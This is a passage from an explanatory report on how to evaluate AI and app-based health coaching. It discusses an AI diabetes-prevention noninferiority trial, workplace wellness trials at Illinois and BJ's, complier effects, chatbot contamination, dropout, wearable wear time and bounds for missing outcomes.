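In the AI group, 31.7% of people succeeded, compared with 31.9% in the human-coached group, even though more people started the AI program (93.4% against 82.7%) and more completed it (63.9% against 50.3%, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025)). For the 5% weight-loss target alone, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports success rates of 20.0% with human coaches and 16.9% with the AI program, but the difference could be due to chance.

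This was a noninferiority trial, which aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a margin set in advance. That can be worth knowing when the new treatment is cheaper or easier to get. Mathioudakis and colleagues set the margin at 15 percentage points. The AI group's success rate was 0.2 points lower, and the lower limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 8.2 points lower. This was within the margin, so the AI program met the criterion for noninferiority.

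A 15-point margin is generous when the human coaches' success rate is 32%, because a program with a true success rate of 17%, barely half the coaches' rate, could count as noninferior. A stricter margin requires a much larger trial. For an 80% chance of passing when the two programs are equally good, a trial needs roughly 120 people per group with a 15-point margin and 1,080 with a 5-point margin. The actual result was better than the margin required, because it makes it unlikely that the program's success rate is more than about 8 points below the human coaches' rate.

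It does not follow that either program helped anyone. The trial had no untreated group, so the evidence of benefit has to come from somewhere else. Write $p_{AI}$ and $p_H$ for the success rates with the AI and the human coaches, and $p_0$ for the rate with no program. Then

$$p_{AI} - p_0 = (p_{AI} - p_H) + (p_H - p_0)$$

The trial estimates the first difference on the right. The second, the benefit of human coaching, has to be borrowed from earlier trials. If 15% of these people would have succeeded with no program, human coaching added about 17 points. Even at the lower limit, the AI would then have added about 9. But if 25% would have succeeded anyway, human coaching added only 7 points, and a loss of 8.2 would wipe that out. (This treats the 31.9% as exact, which it isn't.)

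Nobody measured $p_0$, and it may not be small. In the Alive-PD trial, HbA1c fell by an average of 0.18 points with usual care, just short of the 0.2-point drop that could qualify someone as a success here. The two trials studied different people, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Evaluators usually take the benefit of human coaching from the original Diabetes Prevention Program trial. Johns Hopkins Medicine says the trial showed that people who complete a human-led program are 58% less likely to develop type 2 diabetes. That is strong evidence for the original program, but an evaluator who uses it has to assume that the coaching still works as well when it is remote, during a pandemic, and only half of the people referred complete it. The evaluator also has to rely on surrogates, because the earlier result concerns diabetes itself, while the new trial measured weight, activity and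 blood sugar.

Noninferiority trials have another weakness: a careless trial can make a product look good. If participants in both groups ignore their programs, or the researchers measure outcomes badly, the groups tend to look alike, which makes a noninferiority trial easier to pass. The same problems would hide a real benefit in a trial meant to show that a coach is better than nothing. Adding a third group with no program would help by showing whether human coaching worked in this trial. Where it would be wrong to withhold a proven program for a year, a shorter waiting list is a possible compromise.

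A human coach may not be the most important alternative, either. Mathioudakis and colleagues excluded people taking drugs that affect weight or blood sugar, including metformin and GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic, which made the programs easier to compare. But one physician who reviewed the trial for PREVENTION+, a McMaster University service, thought the more important comparison was between either program and a GLP-1 drug, and expected the drug to work better.

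### What participants preferred

The two programs produced equal results, but participants were more satisfied with the human coaching. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* describes a 2026 follow-up by Lalani and colleagues. After 12 months, 46.5% of the AI group said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human-coached group would have preferred the automated program. Human coaching scored higher on every part of a 30-item questionnaire, with the largest gap in overall satisfaction.

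The AI group started sooner, after 11 days instead of 26, and took part more steadily. People may have found the app convenient but still missed having someone to talk to. A conversational coach might narrow the gap, although the Lausanne students' bond with Alex did not make them walk more.

These preferences matter partly because satisfaction is itself a benefit. They could also change the results outside a trial, where people choose for themselves. A clinic may lose patients who want a person if it offers only the app, or patients who work evenings if it offers only weekly meetings. An evaluator could test whether offering both is better by randomizing some people to a choice of programs.

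### Comparison groups that already have a chatbot

Contamination is the use of the coach, or something like it, by people in the comparison group. In the simplest case, the coaching is equally good in both groups and everyone who uses it benefits equally. Then

$$\text{measured effect} = (u_{\text{offered}} - u_{\text{comparison}}) \times \text{full effect}$$

where $u$ is the share of each group that uses such coaching. If 80% of the offered group and 30% of the comparison group use it, the trial shows 0.5 of the full effect. With a clean comparison group it would show 0.8. Because the number of people a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the effect, the contaminated trial needs (0.8/0.5)², or about 2.6 times, as many. If the comparison group's chatbots are only half as good as the coach, the trial shows 0.65 of the full effect.

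Contamination on this scale is plausible. About a third of US adults in the Pew survey already used chatbots for health, and people who volunteer for a trial of an AI coach are probably more interested in AI than average. Some participants who aren't given the coach may ask ChatGPT for an exercise plan instead.

The older precautions work poorly against this. In the Japanese kidney trial, the researchers saw patients one at a time, held no group sessions and did not tell them who else had the app. That can work for an app that the comparison group cannot get. Evaluators can also randomize whole households or workplaces, so that a husband in the comparison group doesn't read his wife's coaching messages. This makes the estimate less precise, because people who live or work together tend to resemble each other, and it doesn't keep the comparison group from using a chatbot that is open to anyone.

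Asking the comparison group to avoid chatbots is hard to enforce and may spoil the comparison. If a company wants to know what its coach would add to people's health today, the chatbots people already use are part of the counterfactual, and 0.5 is the right answer. But 0.5 is too low for a health agency that wants to know whether AI coaching works at all. Before the trial starts, the evaluator has to decide which of these effects to estimate.

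In a trial against human coaches, contamination makes it easier for the AI to appear as effective. If people with a human coach also ask a chatbot to plan their meals, the two groups become more alike, which may hide a real difference between the programs. This was probably a minor problem for Mathioudakis and colleagues, whose trial began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and finished in December 2024. It would be a bigger problem for anyone repeating the trial now.

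In any of these designs, the evaluator should record AI use in both groups, including which tools people use and what they ask about. Monthly questions about chatbots might prompt people to try one, so it is safer to ask most of these questions at the end, or to use phone records if participants agree. People in the comparison group who use a chatbot should stay in the analysis, as should people in the offered group who switch the coach off.

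## Separating the coach's effect from the kind of people who use it

Keeping people in the offered group even if they never opened the app helps avoid mistaking differences between users and non-users for an effect of the coach. Three economists analyzed one workplace wellness program both ways. The program seemed to cut medical spending by more than $100 a month per person when they compared participants with non-participants, but they found no sign of a saving when they compared the randomized groups.

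### Who joined the Illinois program

For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) designed iThrive, a wellness program for employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. In July 2016 they invited 12,459 employees to fill in a 15-minute survey, and 4,834 did. They offered iThrive to 3,300 of these people, chosen at random. The other 1,534 formed a control group that could not join.

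iThrive ran for two years. Each year started with a health screening and an online questionnaire about habits, followed by activities such as tai chi, weight management or help with quitting smoking. Employees could take part during paid working hours, and those who completed everything earned between $50 and $650 over the two years. In the first year 56% of the offered group completed the screening and questionnaire, 27% completed a fall activity and 22% completed a spring one.

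The researchers also had insurance claims and gym records from before iThrive started. In that period, participants' medical spending was $1,384 a year lower than that of people who were offered the program but didn't take part. (Jones and colleagues (2018) put the figure at $1,393 in a working paper.) Participants had also visited the campus gym on about two more days a year and were 9 percentage points more likely to have run in the local marathon or one of its shorter races. iThrive can't have caused these differences, because they existed before it started.

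Some differences did not suggest that participants were healthier. Participants were less likely than non-participants to have very high medical bills, but also less likely to have none. People who completed an activity in the fall had taken more sick leave beforehand than those who didn't. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health* reports that larger payments for the screening made participation more even across types of employees, while larger payments for activities widened the participation gap between people with healthy and less healthy habits. An AI coach that rewards long streaks of exercise might likewise attract people who already exercise.

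### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

A randomized trial can measure how much of the gap between users and non-users comes from the coach. Suppose an evaluator offers a coach to a random half of a large group and withholds it from the other half, the control group. Half of the people offered the coach use it. Within the offered group, users average 7,900 steps a day and non-users average 6,500, a gap of 1,400. The offered group as a whole averages 7,200 steps, and the control group averages 7,000.

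The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered the coach, counting everyone randomized whether or not they used it. Here it is 7,200 − 7,000, or 200 steps. The complier effect is the average effect on people who use the coach when offered it and would not otherwise use it. To find it, we have to work out how many steps those people would have taken without the coach.

| | People who would use the coach if offered | People who would not | Average |
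|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | 7,900 | 6,500 | 7,200 |
| Not offered | 7,500 | 6,500 | 7,000 |

The evaluator can observe every number in the table except the two in the middle of the bottom row. Because the offer was random, about half of the control group would have used the coach if offered it. The other half should walk the same 6,500 steps as the non-users in the offered group, since neither group uses the coach. The control group averages 7,000 steps, so its would-be users must walk 7,500. Using the coach therefore adds 400 steps, and the remaining 1,000 steps of the gap between users and non-users are selection bias.

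The same reasoning works when some of the control group gets the coach anyway. The offer changes nothing for people who would use the coach either way, or for people who would never use it. The whole intention-to-treat effect must then come from the compliers, who make up a share $u_{\text{offered}} - u_{\text{control}}$ of the people in the trial, where $u$ is again the share of each group that uses the coach. Rearranging the contamination formula gives the average effect on them:

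$$\text{complier effect} = \frac{\bar{Y}^{\text{offered}} - \bar{Y}^{\text{control}}}{u_{\text{offered}} - u_{\text{control}}}$$

In the example this is 200 ÷ 0.5, or 400 steps. The intention-to-treat effect needs only a random offer, complete data and no influence of one group on the other. The complier effect needs three more assumptions:

1. The offer affects people only by getting them to use the coach. If it comes with a free watch, people who ignore the coach may still walk more because of the watch. The same problem arises if the evaluator defines a user as someone who opens the app every week, because people who open it twice a month may benefit a little while counting as non-users.

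2. Nobody does the opposite of what the offer encourages. This would fail if some people would have found a coach themselves but refuse one that their employer recommends.

3. The offer changes how many people use the coach, preferably by a lot. If it raises use by only 5 percentage points, the formula multiplies everything by 20, and an error of 20 steps in the comparison becomes an error of 400.

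Dividing by the share of compliers increases the effect and its standard error by about the same factor, so it doesn't make the evidence stronger. With 1,000 people in each group and the same variation in steps as in the earlier example, the intention-to-treat effect of 200 steps has a standard error of about 130, and the complier effect of 400 steps has a standard error of about 270. Both effects are about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

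A health agency deciding whether to offer a coach needs the intention-to-treat effect, which matches this report's definition of the net effect. Someone deciding whether to use the coach will care more about the complier effect, but this is an average for people who took up this particular offer, so it doesn't predict what would happen if an insurer required everyone to use the coach.

### The same program analyzed both ways

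Jones and colleagues calculated the complier effect of iThrive from the randomized groups, counting people as participants if they completed the first screening and questionnaire. They then ignored the control group and compared participants with non-participants, as many earlier studies of wellness programs had done. The table gives their first-year results, before and after adjusting for people's recorded traits.

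| Outcome | Participants vs. non-participants | Same, adjusted | Randomized | Same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending, dollars a month | −137 | −104 | +18 | +52 |
| Campus gym visits, days a year | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Ran in the local race, percentage points | +5.9 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| Left the job, percentage points | −8.0 | −6.3 | −2.2 | −2.3 |

None of the randomized estimates in the table differs clearly from zero. The left-hand estimates, by contrast, include an adjusted saving of $104 a month for iThrive. iThrive cost an average of $271 per participant in its first year, so that saving would return about $4.60 for every dollar spent.

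The randomized estimates are also imprecise. The adjusted spending estimate of +$52 has a 99% interval of roughly −$101 to +$205, which only just excludes the observational estimate of −$104. Because the observational estimate has a wide margin of error too, the spending results alone leave some doubt about whether selection explains the difference. The race results are clearer evidence of selection, and participants' lower spending and healthier habits before the program also suggest it.

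### Why adjusting for recorded traits may fail

The adjustment in Illinois used far more information than most app companies have. The researchers knew people's age, sex, race, pay, and previous spending and gym visits, and they had survey answers about smoking, exercise, chronic illness and mood. A statistical procedure chose the most useful of these traits and combinations of them.

The adjustment removed about 60% of the difference between the observational and randomized estimates for gym visits, but none of it for spending. The two spending estimates were about $155 a month apart before the adjustment and about $156 after it, although the uncertainty in both makes that comparison rough.

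Adjustment can fail when people join a program for reasons that no database records. Even after adjustment, iThrive participants were 6.3 percentage points less likely than non-participants to leave their jobs during the year. The program may have led a few people to stay, but it is also likely that some people who were already planning to quit didn't book a health screening. After 30 months, employees offered the program were no less likely to have left than those in the control group.

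A New Year's resolution can lead someone both to start using an AI coach and to exercise more, which makes the coach look more effective than it is. Suppose users and non-users have the same age, income and past step counts, but 60% of users have just resolved to get fit, compared with 30% of non-users. If the resolution adds 2,000 steps a day with or without a coach, users will walk an average of 600 more steps a day than non-users even if the coach does nothing. Matching the groups on past step counts doesn't remove this difference, because those steps were recorded before the resolution.

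Adjusting for the wrong trait can also create an error. If a coach helps people lose weight and the weight loss lowers their blood pressure, comparing users and non-users who weigh the same after six months hides part of the benefit. An evaluator should adjust only for traits measured before anyone gets the coach.

### Results after two years

In the first year, iThrive had no significant effect on 40 of the 42 outcomes that Jones and colleagues examined (37 of 39 in the working paper). The two exceptions were that people offered the program were more likely to say they had ever had a health screening and more likely to believe that management cared about health and safety.

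The longer results were similar. After 30 months, medical spending in the offered group was $40 a month lower, with a standard error of $48. Because a few very large hospital bills can distort this average, the researchers also compared spending with the top 1% of bills capped. The offered group then spent $6 more, with a 95% interval from $34 less to $45 more. The difference in gym visits was 0.001 days a year.

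*Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health, Health Beliefs* (Reif, Chan and colleagues, 2020) found no significant effect of iThrive after two years on weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar, diagnoses or doctor visits. People offered the program were more likely to say they had a primary care physician (92.2% against 86.1%). They also rated their own chances of obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high blood sugar slightly lower. Asking employees whether iThrive had made them healthier might therefore have produced encouraging answers, even though their measurements were no better.

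Some of these results are precise enough to rule out even small benefits. For example, the interval for systolic blood pressure excludes an average fall of more than 1.5 mmHg. Other results are much less precise, and the trial could have missed a fall of 0.1 emergency room visits per person, compared with an average of 0.28 in the control group. The physical measurements come only from the 1,761 people who attended the final screening, so they depend on who came back.

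### The BJ's trial

Song and Baicker tested a different program at BJ's Wholesale Club, a US warehouse retailer, and randomized whole worksites instead of individual employees. Colleagues who eat lunch together therefore all get the same offer, so any influence they have on each other counts as part of the program's effect. Randomizing also removes selection by employers. Baicker points out in Harvard Medical School's *Do Wellness Programs Work* that firms that choose to run a program may already have more health-conscious employees. Clinics that adopt an AI coach early may likewise have more health-conscious patients.

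*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) compared 20 worksites that got a wellness program (4,037 employees) with 140 that did not (28,937 employees). Dietitians ran eight modules on subjects such as nutrition, exercise and stress. After 18 months, two of 80 outcomes had improved significantly, and both were self-reported. The share of people who said they exercised regularly was 8.3 percentage points higher at the worksites with the program (95% interval 3.9 to 12.8), and the share who said they were actively managing their weight was 13.6 points higher (7.1 to 20.2). None of the 10 clinical measures, 38 measures of medical spending and use, or 3 employment measures changed significantly.

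To calculate the complier effect, the share of users has to come from the same people as the outcome, and the weight result shows why. J-PAL reports that about 35% of eligible BJ's employees took part in the program. Dividing the 13.6-point weight result by 0.35 gives a complier effect of 39 percentage points. That is hard to believe, because 55% of the control group already said they were managing their weight, so only 45% could have started. The 35% may be too low for this calculation, because fewer than half of employees answered the survey and people in the program may have been more willing to answer it. If 70% of those who answered had taken part, the complier effect would be 19 points.

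By the third year, the study compared 25 worksites with the program to 135 without it, according to MedCity News. BenefitsPRO's *Wellness program study shows mixed findings after three years* (2021) reports that employees at the worksites with the program still described healthier behavior. There was still no significant improvement in health measures, medical or drug spending, absenteeism or job performance.

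### The promise of $3.27 for every dollar

Both trials contradicted a well-known estimate. *Workplace Wellness Programs Can Generate Savings*, by Katherine Baicker, David Cutler and Zirui Song (2010), pooled earlier studies and found that medical costs fell by $3.27 and absence costs by $2.73 for every dollar spent on wellness programs. Two of the three researchers later ran the BJ's trial.

Jones and colleagues checked whether their results were consistent with those savings. The first year of iThrive cost $152 per person offered it. At the most favorable end of the 99% interval, annual medical costs fell by $396 per person, or $2.61 per dollar spent. For absence, the most favorable figure was a saving of $0.60 per dollar spent. Both are below the 2010 estimates.

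The best estimate is that medical spending rose slightly, but the more usual 95% interval still allows a saving of about $250 a year per person, or $1.66 for every dollar spent, so this doesn't prove that iThrive lost money. The true return would be somewhat lower than $1.66, because the $152 cost figure leaves out paid time off and the fixed costs of running the program.

Selection bias probably explains part of the difference from earlier research, but not all of it. Jones and colleagues collected 112 earlier estimates of the effect of wellness programs on medical spending and absence, and their own 95% confidence intervals excluded 84% of these estimates. Among the estimates from randomized trials, their intervals excluded 21 of 22. Another likely cause is publication bias, where studies with striking results are more likely to be published. In the studies that gave enough information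 to check, results that weren't statistically significant were only about a third as likely to be published as significant savings.

### Were the programs too weak, too short or too little used?

Some people in the wellness industry thought the BJ's program was too weak to be a fair test. Jim Pshock, the head of Bravo Wellness, told KFF Health News that rewards below $400 mostly pay people for things they would have done anyway. An editorial published with the trial suggested that broad programs may lack the intensity, duration and focus to have large effects quickly. BJ's employees completed an average of 1.3 of the eight modules.

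The Illinois researchers randomized the size of the rewards, so they could test part of Pshock's argument. In the 2018 working paper, 47% of people completed the screening and questionnaire with no payment for doing so, 59% with $100 and 63% with $200. So the first $100 persuaded some people to take part who otherwise wouldn't have. But the second $100 brought in so few more that each extra participant cost $1,750. Bigger payments for taking part would probably not have made iThrive succeed, although payments for exercising more might have worked better.

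The argument about focus is stronger, and narrow confidence intervals don't rule it out. The control group in Illinois had an average systolic blood pressure of 122, so there was little room for improvement. A program could help the minority with high blood pressure a great deal and barely change the average. Miller (2021), in *Study Stokes Fresh Scrutiny of Wellness Programs' Value*, notes other research in which helping people manage chronic conditions led to lasting improvements. The original Diabetes Prevention Program, which was intensive and aimed at high-risk people, also worked much better than these two programs.

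Short follow-up is a good explanation for seeing no change in heart disease after two or three years, but a weaker one for seeing no change in behavior, which has to come first. After 30 months, the 95% interval for gym visits excluded an increase of more than about 0.7 days a year per person offered iThrive. People may have exercised elsewhere, but the gym records show no sign of a benefit that was still growing. Employers also have limited time to see a benefit. HealthPayerIntelligence quotes the BJ's researchers' figure that US workers stay with an employer for a median of 4.2 years.

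The last objection is that many people never took part, which dilutes the intention-to-treat effect. We can correct for this by dividing the effect by the share who did. For medical spending in the first year, the favorable end of the 95% interval was a saving of $21 a month per person offered iThrive. Dividing by 0.56 gives about $38 per participant, still far less than the $104 that the observational comparison suggested. For blood pressure, the same correction makes the largest fall within the interval about 2.6 mmHg per participant, which would be a worthwhile benefit. The trial could therefore have missed a modest effect on blood pressure because of partial participation, but not the large savings that earlier studies suggested.

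### Volunteers and later users

Randomization makes the two groups in a trial similar to each other, but both can still differ from the people who didn't enroll. Only 39% of the employees invited to the Illinois study enrolled. Before the program, those who enrolled had spent about $480 a month on medical care, compared with $579 for those who didn't. About 11% of those who enrolled had run in the local race, compared with 7% of those who didn't. Of the people offered iThrive, 56% took part, so participants represented only about 22% of the workforce.

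This kind of selection doesn't bias the trial's estimate for the people in it, but the estimate can be wrong when a company uses it to predict the effect on its customers. Suppose a coach adds 400 steps a day for inactive people and 100 for people who are already active. If 70% of the volunteers are active, the average effect in the trial is 190 steps. If only 40% of later users are active, the average effect for them is 280 steps. The trial's estimate could also be too high, because volunteers may be more willing to follow advice than people who got the coach free with a new watch.

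An evaluator can reweight the results to match the mix of later users, as in this example, but only for traits that the trial recorded. If volunteers are unusually determined and nobody measured determination, reweighting will fail for the same reason that adjustment did. A better solution is to recruit people the way the coach will eventually reach them. If a health insurer plans to offer a coach to all its members, an evaluator could randomize the offer among all of them, without first asking for volunteers, and follow them through insurance claims. The BJ's trial came close to this for spending, because its claims data didn't depend on who answered a survey.

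### What carries over to AI coaches

The selection problem almost certainly carries over, given how much chatbot users in the Pew survey differed from other people. But the bias may not always make the product look better than it is. Someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain every week may be sicker than someone who never asks about health, so comparing users with non-users could make a helpful chatbot look harmful. An evaluator can't safely assume that the true effect is smaller than the observed one.

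The lack of benefit from iThrive and the BJ's program doesn't carry over so easily, because neither program used anything like a modern AI coach. An employee in Illinois might have attended one class a week for a couple of months, while Google's coach can respond to last night's sleep and suggest a different workout this morning. That might work better, or people might start ignoring it within a few months, and we can't tell which from evidence about tai chi classes in 2016.

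Google's coach also costs less than iThrive, at $99 a year compared with $271 per participant, so a much smaller benefit could justify it. But small benefits are hard to detect in medical bills. The coach would have to reduce medical spending by about $8 a month per user to pay for itself. The Illinois researchers had spending data for about 3,200 people. Even if everyone offered the coach used it, a trial with equally variable spending data would need roughly 140,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an $8 monthly saving.

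## Handling people who stop using the coach or stop reporting

Most trials of health apps rely on people answering questionnaires or wearing a device for months, and many people stop. Insurance claims, by contrast, still provide data on employees who lose interest in a wellness program.

People who stop using the coach still count in the average for the group offered it, because stopping is part of the coach's result. For example, someone may delete the coach in March and still answer the survey in June. The result is harder to measure when people don't report their outcomes, which can happen even if they use the coach every day.

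### How many people stop

Outside trials, most people stop using health apps quickly. *When and Why Adults Abandon Lifestyle Behavior and Mental Health Mobile Apps* (Kidman, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 studies with 525,824 participants. A median of about 70% of users had stopped within 100 days, although some studies counted one week without use as stopping and others required four weeks.

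People tend to keep using an app for longer in a trial than outside one, perhaps because they volunteered and researchers remind them. AJMC's *Addressing Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Mental Health Apps* (2025) describes a pooled analysis of 79 trials of apps for depression and anxiety, in which 92.4% of participants started using the app and adherence averaged 61.8%. A coach that helps people only while they use it will probably do less good after release than in trials like these.

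In the same analysis, an average of 18.6% of participants had dropped out by the end of the program and 28.4% by a later follow-up. These averages are a poor guide for planning, because the analysis suggests a new trial could lose from 2% to 68% of its participants by the end of the program.

Differential attrition occurs when the groups being compared lose participants or data at different rates or for different reasons. App groups usually lose more people. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) found average dropout of 28.0% in app groups and 23.7% in comparison groups across 169 trials. The researchers judged only 47% of the trials to be at low risk of bias from dropout. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, an analysis of 41 chatbot trials, also found more dropout among people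 who got the chatbot.

The people who leave may differ from those who stay. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial with 285 participants, significantly more people left the chatbot group than the control group. Those who had left by the one-month follow-up had started with worse depression and anxiety. The chatbot group may therefore have looked healthier than the control group partly because it had lost more of its distressed members.

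Equal dropout rates don't rule out bias from dropout. Suppose 20% of each group stops reporting, but the coached people leave because they failed and are tired of reminders, while the controls leave because they are already fit and see no point in another survey. Comparing those who remain would make the coach look better than it is.

### Why results among active users mislead

Suppose 50 of a coach's 100 users get fitter, but all of them would have done so without it. Forty of those 50 keep using the app because they enjoy watching their progress, while only 15 of the other 50 keep using it. Of the 55 active users, 40 (73%) have got fitter, compared with 10 of the 45 who stopped (22%). The company could truthfully advertise that active users are three times as likely to get fitter as those who stop.

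The active-user fallacy is to treat a link between continued use and improvement as an effect of use. Self-weighing provides an example. Helander, Vuorinen and colleagues (2014), in *Are Breaks in Daily Self-Weighing Associated with Weight Gain?*, found that 40 people in a health program lost weight while they weighed themselves daily and risked gaining it during breaks of more than a month. Daily weighing might help, but overeating can also come before a missed weigh-in. *Frequency of Self-Weighing and Weight Change* describes a study in which people who ate more on a given day were more likely to skip the scale the next morning.

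People who are getting better may also answer more questionnaires. Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Digital Health Studies*, reanalyzed two trials of depression apps. At any given time, people whose depression had clearly improved were about 22% less likely to stop answering. Part of this link may arise because the researchers judged improvement from each person's last answer, and people who answered for longer had more time to improve.

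Results among people who use an app can look different from results among everyone offered it. *Effectiveness of the Offer of the Smoke Free Smartphone App* (Jackson, Kale and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly offered a stop-smoking app to about half of 3,143 smokers who wanted to quit. Seven months later, 6.8% of the group offered the app and 7.0% of the comparison group said they had not smoked for six months. Among the 395 people who took up the offer, the figure was 12.7%.

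Jackson and colleagues conclude that the app increased quitting among people who downloaded it, although they acknowledge that downloaders may have been more serious about quitting. The 1,169 people in the offered group who didn't download it had a quit rate of only 4.9%. The gap between them and the downloaders could come from selection bias, as in the Illinois program. Downloaders may also have been more willing to answer the survey, which would widen the gap because the researchers counted nonrespondents as still smoking.

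The fallacy can also hide a benefit, because some people stop when they no longer need help. Kidman and colleagues recorded reaching a fitness goal as one reason for quitting. *Validation of a patient-based strategy for ambulatory monitoring of oncological pain* studied an app for cancer pain. Five of the 16 non-users interviewed said their symptoms were under control, but of the 20 patients who stopped using the app after 12 weeks, 16 had died. An evaluator can't tell from the app's logs whether someone who stopped was doing well or badly.

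### Wearables left in a drawer

Step counts from a wristband can make it hard to tell whether an outcome is missing. According to *An R Shiny App for a Chronic Lower Back Pain Study*, a Fitbit records zero steps when nobody is wearing it, so a zero may mean that the person was inactive or that they weren't wearing the device.

Suppose everyone in a trial walks 7,000 steps on five days of the week and 4,000 on the other two, an average of 6,143 a day. The coach has no effect on walking, but its reminders get people to wear their fitness band every day, while the control group doesn't wear it on the two less active days. If the evaluator counts those days as zeros, the control group averages 5,000 steps and the coach appears to increase walking by 1,143 steps a day. If the evaluator drops those days, the control group averages 7,000 and the coach appears to reduce walking by 857.

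The choice of which days to include can substantially change average step counts. Baroudi, Zernicke and colleagues (2025), in *Using Wear Time for the Analysis of Consumer-Grade Wearables' Data*, compared average steps across all days with the average for days when people wore their Fitbit at least 80% of the time. The averages differed by almost 2,000 steps for young cancer patients, but by fewer than 15 for one group of caregivers who wore theirs nearly all day. Wear time fell during the study in every group, and some people never wore the Fitbit at all.

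Strict rules about which days count can exclude the people an evaluator most needs data on. Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Population differences in wearable device wear time*, applied a common rule that keeps only days with at least 10 hours of wear. The rule removed 74.4% of days for people with major depression and 20.9% for healthy controls. However, they counted an hour as worn only if it contained steps, so they may have mistaken some hours in bed for hours without the band.

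Some researchers also discard any day below 1,000 steps, as in *Exploring Wearables to Focus on the “Sweet Spot” of Physical Activity*. In the trial behind that study, keeping those days made no significant difference. In a trial of an AI coach, though, the rule could delete the days when someone was resting a knee injured by following the coach's advice.

Heart rate is a better sign of wear, because a Fitbit leaves it blank when nobody is wearing the band. In *Multiple imputation approaches for epoch-level accelerometer data in trials*, Tackney, Williamson and colleagues (2023) propose estimating only the missing stretches of a day, so the evaluator keeps the morning's steps even if the band comes off at 6 p.m. Dividing steps by hours worn is simpler but risky, since some people put the band on mainly to exercise. Adjusting for wear time is also risky, because the coach may have changed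 how long people wear the band.

### How missing answers can reverse a result

Suppose a trial offers a coach to 1,000 people and has 1,000 controls. In the coached group, 600 people report their outcome, and 300 of them met their exercise goal. In the control group, 800 report, and 320 of them met it. The coach's estimated effect depends on what the evaluator assumes about the 400 coached people and 200 controls who didn't report.

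| Assumption about people who didn't report | Coached, met goal | Controls, met goal | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50% | 40% | +10 |
| None met the goal | 30% | 32% | −2 |
| No missing coached person did, every missing control did | 30% | 52% | −22 |
| Every missing coached person did, no missing control did | 70% | 32% | +38 |

The last two rows are assumption-free bounds. Whatever the missing people did, the difference among these 2,000 people must lie between −22 and +38 points. The width of 60 points is simply the 40% missing from one group plus the 20% missing from the other, so recruiting more people wouldn't narrow it. (Chance adds further uncertainty when the evaluator generalizes beyond the trial.)

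If $q_c$ and $q_n$ are the percentages of missing coached people and missing controls who met the goal, the difference in points is

$$-2 + 0.4\,q_c - 0.2\,q_n$$

This formula lets readers test their own assumptions. If missing controls did as well as the controls who reported, $q_n$ is 40, and the coached group does better overall only if more than 25% of its missing members met the goal. That threshold is half the rate among coached people who reported. A reader who thinks the missing coached people did much worse than that has reason to doubt that the coach helped.

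The bounds are narrower if we assume that being offered the coach never makes anyone more likely to report. Under that assumption, about 200 of the 800 controls who reported would not have done so if they had been offered the coach. If all 200 met the goal, the success rate among the other 600 controls is 20%. If none did, it is 53%. The coach's effect on people who would report either way is therefore between −3 and +30 points.

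Counting missing people as failures can make a harmless coach look harmful if more people are missing from the coached group than from the comparison group. Researchers often count them this way because it seems cautious. One month into the Smoke Free trial, 16.3% of the app group and 22.5% of the comparison group answered the survey. Counting everyone else as not having tried to quit made the app appear to reduce quit attempts by 25%, a statistically significant result. Among people who answered, slightly more of the app group had tried to quit (70.6% against 68.4%). Jackson and colleagues think the unequal response rates probably caused the apparent harm.

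For the trial's main outcome, the quit rates in the two groups were 6.8% and 7.0% when missing people were counted as smokers, and 17.6% and 15.6% when they were excluded. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups with any of their methods for handling the missing data. Without assumptions about the missing people, the difference could be anywhere from about −55 to +61 percentage points, but the extremes are implausible because they require every missing person in one group to have quit smoking.

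### Getting the missing outcomes back

The best remedy is to collect outcomes independently of the coach, so that fewer are lost. In an earlier trial, *Relative effectiveness of a full versus reduced version of the ‘Smoke Free’* app, the follow-up questionnaire came through the app, and only 8.5% of people with the full version and 6.5% with the reduced version answered. For the later trial, Jackson and colleagues used email, text messages and phone calls, and cut the survey to one question for people who hadn't replied. They got final answers from 35%, which is still low but about four times the earlier rate.

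When many people still haven't responded, an evaluator can choose some of them at random and spend heavily on reaching them. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example picks 100 of the 400 missing coached people and 100 of the 200 missing controls, and pays them enough that they all answer. If 20 of the coached people and 30 of the controls met the goal, the formula gives −2 + 8 − 6, or zero. The 10-point gain disappears, and the new estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. If 20 people in each subsample still refuse, the bounds are 12 points wide instead of 60. Picking people at random is essential because the easiest people to reach probably resemble those who already answered.

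Multiple imputation costs less but requires a stronger assumption. The evaluator predicts each missing outcome from recorded information, such as age and earlier answers, and adds random variation to reflect uncertainty. The evaluator repeats this many times, analyzes each completed dataset, and combines the results. The standard version assumes that people with the same recorded information have similar outcomes whether or not they reported. In the worked example, if the predictions used only each person's group, imputation would give the same 10-point gain as leaving the missing people out.

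Imputation works better when people have answered several times before they stop. In the depression trials that Hamitouche and colleagues studied, 1,108 of 2,201 people answered nothing after the first assessment, so any prediction for them has to rely on how they were before the trial began. If someone stops answering because they have just relapsed, the relapse won't show up in their earlier answers.

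### What the Character.AI correction assumes

A selection model also tries to correct for unrecorded reasons why people stop reporting. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, used one in a survey of people who chat with AI characters on Character.AI. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues kept them in the main analysis with their use recorded as zero.

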